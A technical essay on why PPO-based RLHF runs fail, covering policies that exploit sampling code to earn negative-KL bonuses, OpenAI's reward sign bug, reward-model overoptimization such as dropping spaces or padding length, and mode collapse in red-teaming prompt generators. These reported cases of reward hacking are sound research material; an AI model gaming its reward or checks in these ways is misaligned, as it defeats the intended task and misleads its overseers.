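In October 2020, a TRL user was training a text generator to score well on BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a text shares with a human-written one. The measured KL was negative, and the model was slowly diverging and producing garbage. Von Werra, TRL's author, replied that he had seen negative KL twice. Both times, the policy had exploited the text-generation function, for example through padding or the minimum length. He said the policy assigned "astronomically small" log-probabilities to tokens that the function had forced, and that a properly sampled policy should never have a negative KL. The discussion is in issue 11 of TRL's GitHub repository, and Hugging Face hosts a copy.

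His account is good evidence that this happened in practice, since he was describing his own runs. It doesn't include measured values or text samples, so it is unclear how much reward the policies gained or what they wrote.

Von Werra solved this by writing his own sampling function, respond_to_batch, which gave him full control over how tokens were drawn. The early README uses it in its first example. In January 2021, in issue 15, he explained that he needed a simple function because the model would exploit several aspects of the standard one. He also said that TRL recomputed the probabilities after generating the text because keeping generation separate from training made the trainer easier to use, and combining them would have saved little time. But the separation also let the sampler and the KL calculation disagree without causing an error.

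The user with the BLEU reward traced the negative KL to greedy decoding, which von Werra had recommended a few days earlier. After the user fixed this, the KL ranged from 1.5 to 16, but the reward and the quality of the sentences kept falling. The starting model already scored between 90 and 100 on most of its training texts and about 19 on new ones, and von Werra suspected overfitting.

TRL later returned to the standard generation function with its extra rules switched off. Hugging Face recommends random sampling with no minimum length and no top-k or top-p limit. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. The FAQ warns that exploiting a bug in the generation code can be much easier than learning the intended task.

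The film-review exercise in the early manual follows this advice. It varies the length by drawing a maximum of 4 to 15 tokens for each text, which doesn't alter any probabilities. But its code then treats the last n tokens of the output as the policy's response, where n is the maximum it drew. If the policy stops early, those tokens include some of the prompt, and the program scores words from a real review as if the policy had chosen them. This is the same kind of mismatch, though it was probably rare at first because GPT-2 seldom stops after a few words.

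TRL also gained a warning for negative KL, which suggests checking the generation settings. In the forum post *Unstable PPO training*, someone training Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model quotes the warning with a KL of −5,529.82. At a β of 0.2, that would be a bonus of more than 1,100. Another warning put the average ratio of new to old token probabilities at about 2 × 10^15, compared with about 1 in a healthy run. The program soon began producing invalid numbers. That ratio points to a numerical breakdown, which a lower learning rate only delayed. The sampler may have contributed, especially as the user tried setting a minimum length as one fix, but the post doesn't give enough detail to tell.

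### The reversed sign at OpenAI

Code can also reward the wrong text without containing a loophole. In one OpenAI run, a bug made the policy write fluent, sexually explicit text. Reversing the sign of the whole reward r − βK, where K is the log-ratio, would give −r + βK and most likely produce gibberish.

Ziegler and colleagues report that their model optimized for negative sentiment while still being held close to natural language. They don't print the code, but this result makes sense if the penalty's sign changed twice, once on its own and once with the reward as a whole. The two changes would cancel out for the penalty and leave −r − βK, which rewards fluent text with negative sentiment.

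The optimal policy for −r − βK is proportional to ρ · e^(−r/β), so it favors text that the original model finds likely and the raters consider bad. The raters counted explicit text as bad even if its attitude was positive. The starting model had been fine-tuned on novels, so it was presumably far more likely to produce fluent explicit prose than random tokens. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

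The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting raters halt training if they noticed something wrong, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The usual KL readings might not have helped, because the KL penalty was still working.

### Can a different KL estimator close the loophole?

TRL's penalty uses the plain log-ratio of the sampled tokens, which researchers now call the K1 estimator. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described alternatives that vary less from sample to sample. K2 is half the square of the log-ratio. K3 adds a correction to K1 that averages zero under exact sampling and keeps every value at or above zero. With z = ρ/π, the estimators would treat a token from the 99.9% example as follows:

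| Estimator | Formula | Value at z = 1,000 | Effect on reward at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log z | −6.9 | +1.4 |
| K2 | (log z)²/2 | 23.9 | −4.8 |
| K3 | z − 1 − log z | 992 | −198 |

With K2 or K3, the policy would incur a large penalty for putting nearly all the probability on the banned token. However, neither estimator can go negative, so the program could no longer use negative KL estimates as a warning. According to PyTorch's manual for TorchRL, a separate reinforcement learning library, K3 remains nonnegative when the tokens come from another source but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

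K3 has a further drawback when it is part of the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on math problems, with K1 or K3 placed either in the reward or directly in the training loss. K3 in the reward led to collapse. K1 in the reward, which PPO programs had used since 2019, trained stably and was the only one of the four arrangements to give an unbiased gradient for the KL of whole texts. In the loss, K3 trained stably despite its biased gradient, while K1 was unstable at several values of β. These results make it hard to blame K1 in the reward for negative KL, because it works as long as the tokens come from the policy.

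Many current projects use GRPO, a relative of PPO that puts K3 in the loss, so the bonus in the table doesn't arise there. They also tend to use weaker penalties. A GRPO recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets the penalty coefficient to 0.001. At that setting, even with K1 in the reward, a policy using the banned-token trick would earn about 0.14 over 20 tokens instead of 28.

On-policy distillation is more exposed to this exploit. In this method, a student model writes text and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to it. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) uses the log-ratio of teacher to student probability as the entire reward, which is K1 with its sign reversed. If the sampling code banned or filtered tokens, the student could raise this reward by assigning low probability to the tokens it produced, as the GPT-2 policies did.

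### Samplers and trainers that disagree

The underlying mismatch has become more common since 2020 because large training systems now usually generate text with one program and compute updates with another. Even with identical weights, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers and order calculations differently. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that text supposedly from the current policy therefore comes from a slightly different one. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the programs sometimes even assign the highest probability to different tokens.

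TRL's maintainers ran into this in January 2025, when they tested vLLM, a fast text generator, and got different results. In comments on Hugging Face, one of them first suspected the sampling settings, then found that results were much worse when vLLM ran at 16-bit precision. He switched it to 32-bit, and the run was still 2.2 times faster than without vLLM.

Rounding errors do their damage through PPO's updates, rather than by offering the policy anything like the bonus from a banned token. Under exact sampling, if every possible next token did better than expected by the same amount, PPO's pushes on their probabilities would cancel out on average. When the tokens come from a different distribution, some of the push remains. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) call this remainder drift and use a formula for it in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.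 Drift moves the policy toward the sampler's distribution where results are better than expected and away from it where they are worse.

Drift may also explain how PPO could find the banned-token trick even though it never samples the end token and so gets no direct feedback on it. With the end token banned, moving away from the sampler's distribution means giving that token more probability. A series of rewards below the value head's predictions could therefore lead the policy to the trick by accident. Once the bonus exceeded those predictions, the drift would reverse, but PPO would also favor earlier words that led to high-reward positions. This is an inference from the formula, and confirming it would require logs from an affected run.

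Li and colleagues measured how much sampler mismatch hurts accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model for 40 steps, with three runs per setting. With a matched sampler, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. With a sampler that stored its weights in a compressed 8-bit format, it reached 26.4%. With a sampler that kept the starting weights throughout, accuracy fell to 0.2%.

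Subtracting the drift restored the full 46.5% for the compressed sampler but gave only 12.2% for the outdated one. Combining this with reweighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the trainer to its probability under the sampler raised the outdated sampler's result to 32.0%. So these mismatches can ruin a run even when the penalty gives no bonus, and the best correction depends on their cause.

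Altered sampling rules also remain a risk. Li and colleagues list top-p sampling among the causes of mismatch and recommend that the sampler return the probabilities it actually used. They turned such filters off in their own experiments, so they didn't measure how much harm top-p sampling does. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning library has code that applies top-k and top-p filters during the training pass too. Like OpenAI's handling of temperature in 2019, this lets the trainer compute probabilities under the same rules as the sampler.

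## How much of the trouble came from weak starting models and PPO settings?

A run can go wrong even when the sampler and the trainer agree. The starting model may write too badly to produce outputs worth reinforcing, or the PPO settings may let a good model drift. The trlX experiments are relevant to both problems. Havrilla and colleagues trained policies with 160 million to 20 billion parameters and asked people to judge the results.

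### The trlX experiments

The first task was summarizing Reddit posts, with data that OpenAI had published. Havrilla and colleagues first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to models with 440 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters, using 129,772 posts and their summaries. They trained reward models on 92,534 human comparisons, then ran PPO from the SFT models, using the best reward model, a GPT-J, to score policies of every size. At the two largest sizes, people preferred the PPO summaries to those of the same-sized SFT model more than 70% of the time. Across most sizes, the text mentions only "greater than 10% win-rates". This may mean a margin over the baseline, since a literal win rate above 10% could still mean that PPO lost most comparisons.

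The second task was helpful conversation, using comparisons that Anthropic had published. The policies had 160 million, 1.4 billion, 6.9 billion and 20 billion parameters. A GPT-J reward model again did best, picking the reply that people preferred in 72% of test pairs (the appendix gives 71%). Every policy trained against it for 9,000 steps in batches of 128, which is nearly six passes through 200,000 prompts. At every size, people preferred PPO's replies to the SFT model's at least 60% of the time.

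If training ran too long or the penalty was too weak, the policies overfitted heavily to the reward model, which isn't surprising given that it got 28% of ordinary pairs wrong. Early stopping and large batches limited the overfitting. Havrilla and colleagues don't explain how they chose when to stop, and they include no learning curves or examples of overfitted replies, so the bad text could have been anything from repetition to fluent flattery.

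The strength of the penalty is also unclear. The main text gives a constant β of 0.005 for both tasks. The appendix table gives 0.01, along with a KL target of 6, which only matters if a controller adjusts β. The table also lists a batch size of 256, twice the figure in the main text, and eight frozen layers, where the main text has eight unfrozen.

Both β values are weak. The researchers divided rewards by a running standard deviation, so the penalty for 50 nats of drift would be between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation in reward. At the β of 0.15 that OpenAI used for its style tasks, the penalty for the same drift would be 7.5 standard deviations. Because their own penalty was so light, the researchers had to rely heavily on stopping training in time.

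Freezing layers also helped. A policy that can change only its top eight layers has fewer ways to move away from the reference model. Havrilla and colleagues found that freezing lowered the KL divergence, and sometimes they could drop the KL penalty. On a simpler sentiment task, they could freeze about half of a model's layers before the best attainable reward fell.

They also tried ILQL (Implicit Language Q-Learning), an offline method that learns from a fixed set of texts without using a reward model to score new ones. They labeled replies that people preferred +1 and rejected replies −1. ILQL did nearly as well as PPO in the human evaluations and used much less compute. They also had the impression that it overfitted noticeably less, but gave no measurement of this.

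Labels from the reward model worked worse than plain +1 and −1 labels. Havrilla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's mistakes, since it sometimes scored the rejected reply higher. That suggests the overfitting came at least partly from the reward model. A policy can't find text that the reward model overrates if it can't sample new text to be scored.

### Size, fluency and the need for fine-tuning

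Havrilla and colleagues also ran PPO on conversation models that had not undergone SFT. Reward rose only for the models with about 6 billion and 20 billion parameters.

The likely reason is that a small base model rarely produces a helpful reply by chance if it has never seen a conversation between a user and an assistant. If all its samples are about equally bad, the differences in score are mostly noise. Larger base models already gave fairly good replies when prompted suitably, so PPO could reinforce those.

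The reward stays flat in such runs, so a weak starting model can't by itself explain a high score for gibberish.

Small models could also produce bad text after SFT, before any PPO training. In a side experiment, Havrilla and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic conversations and prompted them for a step-by-step guide to playing the guitar. The smallest, with about 125 million parameters, generated "Practicing is key, when you can make more on your practice day". The 1.4-billion-parameter model's output recommended "a good eye-in-air position". Someone who first saw such text after a PPO run might have blamed PPO.

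The human win rates are weaker evidence about the effect of model size than they seem. Each policy was compared with its own SFT baseline, so a 60% win rate at 160 million parameters means improving on a model that wrote very poorly. People also judged only the finished policies. Without a gold reward tracked during training, we can't tell whether small policies began to overfit sooner or got worse faster. Later experiments measured this directly.

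Learning rates and the share of layers left unfrozen also changed along with model size. Eight unfrozen layers are two-thirds of the 12 in the 160-million-parameter Pythia, but less than a fifth of the 44 in GPT-NeoX. The smallest policies therefore had proportionally more freedom to drift.

Six billion parameters is not a reliable threshold for doing without SFT, either. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tried PPO without SFT on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA, and its command of language deteriorated badly. Havrilla and colleagues did not see this at 6.9 billion parameters. Their policy without SFT correctly predicted the last word of a passage 60.5% of the time on the LAMBADA test, compared with 56.4% for the base model. Frozen layers may have protected the policy. LAMBADA also measures prediction, and a policy could still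 predict words well while writing poor replies.

A later study of very small models makes the case for fluency over size. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text, using TRL. They conclude that PPO helps if the SFT model has a perplexity below 20 and the reward model can tell good text from bad. Parameter count matters less in their account, and their perplexity figures show why:

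| SFT model | Children's stories | News articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M | 51.4 | 70.3 | 115.1 |
| SmolLM2, 135M | 7.0 | 18.8 | 24.4 |
| Pythia, 160M | 13.5 | 29.4 | 53.5 |
| SmolLM2, 361M | 5.3 | 12.7 | 16.7 |
| Pythia, 405M | 6.5 | 16.2 | 25.4 |

The newer 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 beats the larger 160M Pythia on all three and is close to the Pythia with three times as many parameters, though the two families split text into tokens differently, so small gaps mean little. By this rule, a hobbyist's GPT-2 could be ready for PPO on simple stories but not on encyclopedia articles. The threshold of 20 still needs testing in other settings, because the reward models in this study learned from artificially damaged text, such as passages cut in half or with their sentences shuffled, which is a much cruder signal than human preference.

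### Fluent models collapsed too

Weak starting models weren't the whole problem, because Zheng and colleagues also saw trouble with a fluent 7-billion-parameter model. They took the model, which had been fine-tuned on a million instructions, and trained it with ordinary PPO. The loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 thought the replies had improved to match. The policy had settled into a few patterns that the reward model scored too highly, a failure the researchers call pattern collapse.

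After the collapse, the replies were longer, and the policy assigned higher probability to each word it produced. The researchers had already looked at the Chinese test pairs on which their reward model's scores differed most from human judgments, and found that the higher-scoring reply was notably longer and tended to contain invented facts. The longer replies from the policy fit that bias.

Zheng and colleagues then tried a series of changes to PPO:

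| Change | What happened | Did it stop the collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Divide rewards by a running standard deviation | Training took the same course | No |
| Subtract the mean reward as well, and clip extreme values | Training was steadier, but KL and reward kept climbing | For a while |
| Normalize and clip advantages | Similar to clipping rewards, but harder to tune | For a while |
| Vary PPO's own clip range | Little effect | No |
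| Add an entropy bonus | Stable at some settings; failed when a threshold changed by 10% | Sometimes |
| Add a KL penalty with β = 0.05 | Replies improved while the KL stayed near zero | Yes |

Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines the KL penalty with reward clipping and several smaller changes, and training stayed stable for 10,000 steps. In human comparisons on harmful English requests, the PPO-max model's replies beat the SFT model's 62% of the time, lost 5% of the time, and tied otherwise. The experiment shows that pattern collapse doesn't require a weak model, but the researchers didn't vary model size, so whether a smaller model would have collapsed sooner is unknown.

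The KL penalty doesn't always prevent it, however. In a 2024 study, Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using four random seeds for each size and a β of 0.05. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1B runs reached KLs of around 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time.

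Those two policies had learned to leave out the spaces. One summary begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continues the same way. The text is still readable, but in Pythia's vocabulary a word without a space before it is a different token. That token is unlikely in running text, so each missing space adds to the KL.

At 85 nats, the penalty comes to 4.25. The two runs still earned more total reward than the others, so the reward model must have overrated this style by more than the penalty took away. Huang and colleagues point out that PPO had worked correctly as an optimizer. The settings had also been good enough for the larger models.

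Each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, so policy size alone may not explain the trouble. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is below chance, while the 2.8B and 6.9B ones agreed on 73% and 77%. Their accuracy on human preferences differed less, at 63%, 67% and 69%. Havrilla and colleagues trained even their 160M policy against a GPT-J reward model, and people still noticed an improvement. They also used early stopping and froze layers, so the comparison isn't clean, but a poor reward model seems at least as good an explanation for the missing spaces as a small policy.

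Huang and colleagues report a similar case in their 2023 reproduction of OpenAI's GPT-2 work. They found summarization training brittle and published some sample outputs. Given a long post about a pregnancy and a strained family, the policy wrote "We're dating now" repeatedly. The reward model scored this output +2.09, and the penalty for 19.45 nats of drift subtracted only 0.59, leaving a total of +1.50.

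These figures imply a β of about 0.03, the value OpenAI had used for the same task. With a β of 0.15, the penalty would have been 2.9 and the total −0.8, so this answer would have scored poorly. Nobody reran the training with a stronger penalty to see what the policy would have written instead.

### Steps that were too large, or missing

In their 2023 reproduction, Huang and colleagues also found an easily overlooked problem with the optimizer. They were translating OpenAI's code from TensorFlow to PyTorch, the framework that TRL uses, and the two frameworks' versions of the Adam optimizer behave differently at the start of training.

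Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, plus a small constant, ε. The constant keeps weights with tiny gradients from taking large steps. In the first updates, the running averages are too close to zero, so Adam corrects them. PyTorch makes the correction before adding ε, and TensorFlow in effect makes it afterwards. At Adam's usual settings, this makes ε effectively about 30 times smaller in PyTorch than in TensorFlow on the first step.

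Suppose Adam's ε and a weight's first gradient are both 0.00001. On the first step, PyTorch moves the weight by 50% of the learning rate and TensorFlow by about 3%. The gap closes over the first few thousand steps.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect by giving both versions the same texts and rewards, recorded from OpenAI's code, and comparing the policies after two epochs. They also wrote a PyTorch optimizer that follows TensorFlow's formula.

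| Measure | TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | Rewritten Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |
| Share of tokens beyond the clip range | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Approximate KL from the previous policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |

The rewritten optimizer brought the updates back in line with OpenAI's. In full training runs, the choice of optimizer made little difference to the smallest GPT-2. It had a larger effect on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Under PyTorch's Adam, that model's KL and score both spiked, and with one random seed the KL reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6. Huang and colleagues interpreted this as overoptimization, but they had no second measure of quality to confirm it. They also suspected a link with negative KL, which larger steps alone can't produce if the sampling is exact.

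Most newcomers trained the smallest GPT-2, so this fault probably didn't ruin many of their runs. But it is evidence against the idea that small models were always more fragile.

Haque and colleagues report a fault that made updates explode when they used bfloat16, a compact number format that keeps only about two to three significant digits. In models below 200 million parameters, some probability ratios passed a million within the first few updates, when they should have been close to 1.

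Rounding can distort PPO. GPT-2's logits, the raw outputs that are converted into probabilities, are often around −110, where bfloat16 can only represent steps of 0.5. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move a logit by a whole step, which multiplies the token's odds by 1.65, far beyond the clip range.

But a ratio of a million requires a log-probability difference of nearly 14, so rounding must have set off something larger. Haque and colleagues switched the whole PPO loop to 32-bit numbers, skipped any small batch with an average ratio above 5, and restored the previous weights whenever invalid numbers appeared. With all their safeguards, every run converged.

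They also found runs in which the policy didn't change at all. To save memory, they trained with LoRA, which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains small added matrices instead. In some setups, the software loaded the matrices from the SFT stage and marked them as fixed too, without any warning. The policy still generated text and the program still computed losses, but no weights could change. Merging the old matrices into the model and attaching new ones solved the problem. Unless someone checks that the matrices are trainable, such a run looks just like one whose model is too weak to improve.

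Batch size affects how reliable each update is. A gradient from a few samples depends heavily on which texts the policy happened to write, so Havrilla and colleagues used at least 128 samples per update and found that this reduced the differences between runs. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass through the prompts, and so less opportunity to overfit. Havrilla and colleagues didn't separate the two effects. Large batches didn't always prevent degenerate outputs, since the 1B policies that dropped their spaces had trained on batches of 512.

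### Normalizing rewards and advantages

Havrilla and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation significantly improved performance, while Zheng and colleagues found that it had no effect. The KL penalty may explain the disagreement, because Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested scaling before they added it. Without a penalty, halving every reward leaves the ranking of texts unchanged, and PPO programs usually rescale the advantages afterwards anyway. With a penalty, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient, β, so scaling could have helped Havrilla and colleagues' trlX runs partly by keeping the balance between score and penalty steady.

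Subtracting the mean and clipping does more, because it limits how much a policy can gain from a single extreme score. If a reward model scores one strange text eight standard deviations above average, clipping at three cuts that score to three. Zheng and colleagues delayed the collapse this way. But the strange text still earns a higher reward than an ordinary one, so the policy keeps moving toward it, only more slowly.

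OpenAI's 2019 code used a third method, whitening. Within each small batch, it subtracts the mean m from the reward at every token, divides by the standard deviation s, and adds the mean back:

new reward = (r − m)/s + m = r/s + m · (1 − 1/s)

The 2024 study compared runs with and without whitening. Whitening made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening had little effect on the quality of the policy's writing.

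The formula may explain the shorter text, because its last term is the same for every token. For a 30-token summary with a score of 4.5 at the end and no KL penalty, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.81, so the last term is about −0.036. If the program ignores padding, 20 extra tokens would lower the policy's total reward by about 0.7. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the last term's sign would flip in batches with a negative mean.

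All three teams also normalized advantages within each batch, but only Zheng and colleagues examined what this contributed. They found that clipping advantages worked about as well as clipping rewards, but that it conflicted with clipping the value model's updates. They advise against combining such adjustments.

### Where the value model starts

PPO calculates advantages using the value model's predictions, so poor predictions make the advantages less accurate. In OpenAI's 2019 code, the value head's weights all started at zero, so it initially predicted a reward of zero for everything. For the 2024 Pythia study, Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's later practice of starting the value model as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score summaries.

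However, a reward model learns to score only complete texts, at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues printed its output at every token of one summary. The output starts at −4.87, stays negative almost throughout, and reaches 0.65 at the end. The first value is far too low as a prediction of the final score, so a value model that starts as a copy of the reward model makes the early words of nearly any summary look much better than expected. In this summary, the difference is about 5.5 for the early words and only 0.4 for the last token.

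Zheng and colleagues tested whether the value model's starting point matters by initializing it once from the reward model and once from the SFT model with a random output layer. Both runs converged to similar results. Training the value model on its own before PPO made the early stages steadier, so they added this step to PPO-max, but it didn't determine whether a run succeeded.

Starting the value model from the reward model can cause trouble when the texts are long. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained models to reason at length about competition mathematics. When they started the value model this way, answers quickly became much shorter and accuracy fell. The value model predicted low scores for unfinished answers, so stopping early counted as a big improvement.

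Yuan and colleagues fixed this by training the value model first and by changing a setting called λ. At its usual value of 0.95, the signal from the final reward shrinks by 5% for every token it travels back through the text. They set λ to 1 for the value model, so that the signal did not shrink, and kept it lower for the policy. Together, the two changes raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0.

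Neither problem can have done as much damage in the early GPT-2 runs. In a 24-token continuation, 29% of the signal still reaches the beginning, whereas almost none does over 1,000 tokens. TRL's early notebooks also gave GPT-2 a new value head instead of copying one from a reward model. This avoided that particular bias, though a badly trained value head could still destabilize a run.

### Teaching a model to stop

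Huang and colleagues warn that padding with the end-of-text token during SFT, as TRL's examples do, can keep the model from learning when to stop. The training code ignores padding, so it also ignores the end-of-text token that marks the end of the summary. The model then often keeps writing after the summary is finished. The team added a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to stop.

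The 2019 code instead sampled a fixed number of tokens, even if the policy had already ended its text. One sample from the brittle summarization run gives a short verdict on a playing card, ends, and then continues with a news story about a family jailed for refusing to leave their home. The news story appears because sampling continued past the end of the text, though a reader could mistake it for a sign that the policy was collapsing.

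Another false alarm came from position numbers, which tell the model where each token is in the sequence. Hugging Face's generation function computes them automatically, and according to a comment in the 2023 code, generation collapsed when the programmers supplied their own. Changing the reward or β would not have fixed this.

In the 2024 study, Huang and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with −1 for summaries that never ended, because the model's scores for unfinished text are meaningless. The fixed score also encouraged the policy to finish within the 53-token limit.

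A score of −1 punishes an unfinished summary only if finished summaries tend to score higher. Huang and colleagues shifted their reward models so that human-written summaries averaged 0. In two of the examples they print, the 6.9B reward model scores summaries from the 1B SFT model at −3.4 and −4.0. A policy that wrote at that level would get a higher reward by never finishing. Their policies evidently got past this stage, but someone who copied the −1 without checking the scale could have trained a model to ramble.

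## Why did some policies collapse onto a few outputs?

Some policies stopped writing something different for each prompt. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) used PPO in trlX to train GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) to write prompts for a second language model. A prompt succeeded if a classifier flagged the second model's response. In one experiment, the policy ended up writing prompts made almost entirely of two words, such as "would you would you would you would you", and 0% of them succeeded.

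If a policy collapses onto a few outputs that score badly, it is not exploiting the reward. The usual remedy for exploitation is a better scorer or a stronger penalty, but in this case the scorer may be fine and the problem is probably in the training.

Casper and colleagues don't report this run's reward, though, and its success rate is only a rough guide. The success rate came from an existing classifier that stood in for human judgment, while the training reward used the log odds from five new classifiers trained to imitate its labels. If those classifiers' probability of success rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the reward would go up by 4.6 while practically every prompt still failed. So the policy may have been increasing its reward by finding prompts that were only slightly more likely to succeed. The new classifiers, which had learned from ordinary sentences, may also have overrated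 strings of "would you". The low success rate makes a training failure more likely but doesn't prove it.

### Paying the policy for variety

The "would you" run tested what happens without a diversity term. In their main runs, Casper and colleagues added a second reward for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. The second language model turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and the program rewarded distance between embeddings. Two runs with this term averaged a 31% success rate. Without any prompt, the second model produced flagged text less than 1% of the time.

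A diversity term can help even when the main reward is uninformative. If nearly every prompt in a batch is "would you would you", any different prompt gets a higher reward than the rest, so PPO tends to make it more likely.

The same thing happened in an experiment with a different target model and classifiers. Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. Casper and colleagues don't give a success rate for those prompts, so the repeated prompt could have been a successful one. They also saw some collapse with the diversity term.

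Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, compared several ways to keep a policy's outputs varied. (Red-teaming means testing a model for bad behavior.) They used PPO to train the smallest GPT-2 to add a few words to the opening of an IMDB review, with the result again serving as a prompt for another model. They ran each method with three random seeds and measured variety by the overlap in wording between outputs and the distance between their embeddings.

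| Change to training | Effect on variety | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger KL penalty | Higher | Lower |
| Higher sampling temperature | Higher, but well short of the novelty rewards | Not the main comparison |
| Entropy bonus alone | Embeddings slightly more varied, wording unchanged | Slightly higher |
| Novelty rewards plus entropy bonus | Highest | About the same as ordinary PPO |

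No value of β gave both variety and success. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which was bad at the task.

The entropy bonus did little because a policy can be random and still repeat itself. For example, a policy that picks evenly among 20 fixed sentences receives the bonus in every batch, however often those sentences have appeared before. The novelty rewards depended on how each output compared with everything the policy had written earlier in training, so the reward for a sentence fell each time the policy reused it.

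However, Hong and colleagues seem to have measured variety over the outputs of a whole training run. A policy that repeated one sentence for a while, then switched to another, would look varied by that measure. The novelty rewards encourage this switching, so we can't tell from the results how varied the final policy was.

They also found that an approach they credit to Casper and colleagues gave less variety than their own. But they describe that approach as rewarding differences between the other model's responses, whereas Casper and colleagues describe comparing the prompts, so the two teams may not have tested the same method.

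### Is a collapsed policy the optimal one?

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring text, even if the scorer is perfect. Korbak and Perez point out that better exploration wouldn't prevent this either. If several texts tied for the highest score, the policy could divide its probability among them in any way and get the same reward.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training destroys variety even among tied texts. They consider a policy that chooses one complete output from a short list, and they remove all sampling noise. Training then changes the odds between outputs i and j at the rate

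d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where p is an output's current probability and a is its advantage. Each advantage is multiplied by the output's own probability. If two outputs are equally good, the likelier one therefore pulls ahead.

Suppose outputs A and B both earn a reward of 1, while C earns 0, and the policy starts with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. Under the equation, by the time C has fallen to 1%, A is about 8 times as likely as B, up from twice as likely. The policy now earns a reward of 1 nearly every time, but it has also lost most of its variety by favoring A over B, which adds no reward.

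Sinha and colleagues describe the divergence as exponential, which overstates it for tied outputs. As C becomes rare, the advantages of A and B shrink toward zero. Each further tenfold increase in the odds then requires C to become roughly a hundred times rarer, which takes longer each time. If all the outputs earn exactly the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change under this equation.

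They tested the idea on a grid with four equally good destinations. The policy trained with GRPO went mostly to one of them despite an entropy bonus. Their fix divides each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group of samples, which cancels the extra factor of p. With this change, the policy visited all four destinations, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a grid with 16 good destinations, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

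The fix would be hard to apply to film reviews. Two sampled reviews are almost never identical, so each would count as occurring once, and dividing by the counts wouldn't change how they compare. It works better for tasks where the program can group outputs, for example by final answer.

### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy's odds between two texts, a and b, are

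π\*(a) / π\*(b) = [ρ(a) / ρ(b)] · e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this ratio to argue that penalized training often aims at a collapsed policy from the start. A modest difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. For two texts that the reference model finds equally likely, a reward gap of 0.5 has these effects:

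| β | Odds in favor of the better text | Share left for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 to 1 | 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10^21 to 1 | 2 × 10^−20 % |

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same ratio to explain reward exploitation, since a weak penalty magnifies the scorer's errors by the same factor. This is one reason collapse and reward exploitation often appear together.

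*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every output that is possible under the reference model keeps a probability above zero. This is mathematically correct but offers little help in practice. At β = 0.01, the weaker text in the table is still possible, but its probability is so small that it will never appear in an experiment.

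The two-text example makes collapse look easier than it is. If 1,000 texts each scored 0.5 below the best one, and all were equally fluent, then at β = 0.1 they would together be about seven times as likely as the best text. A language model can write an enormous number of fluent texts, so the optimal policy may favor one kind of text without collapsing onto a single sentence.

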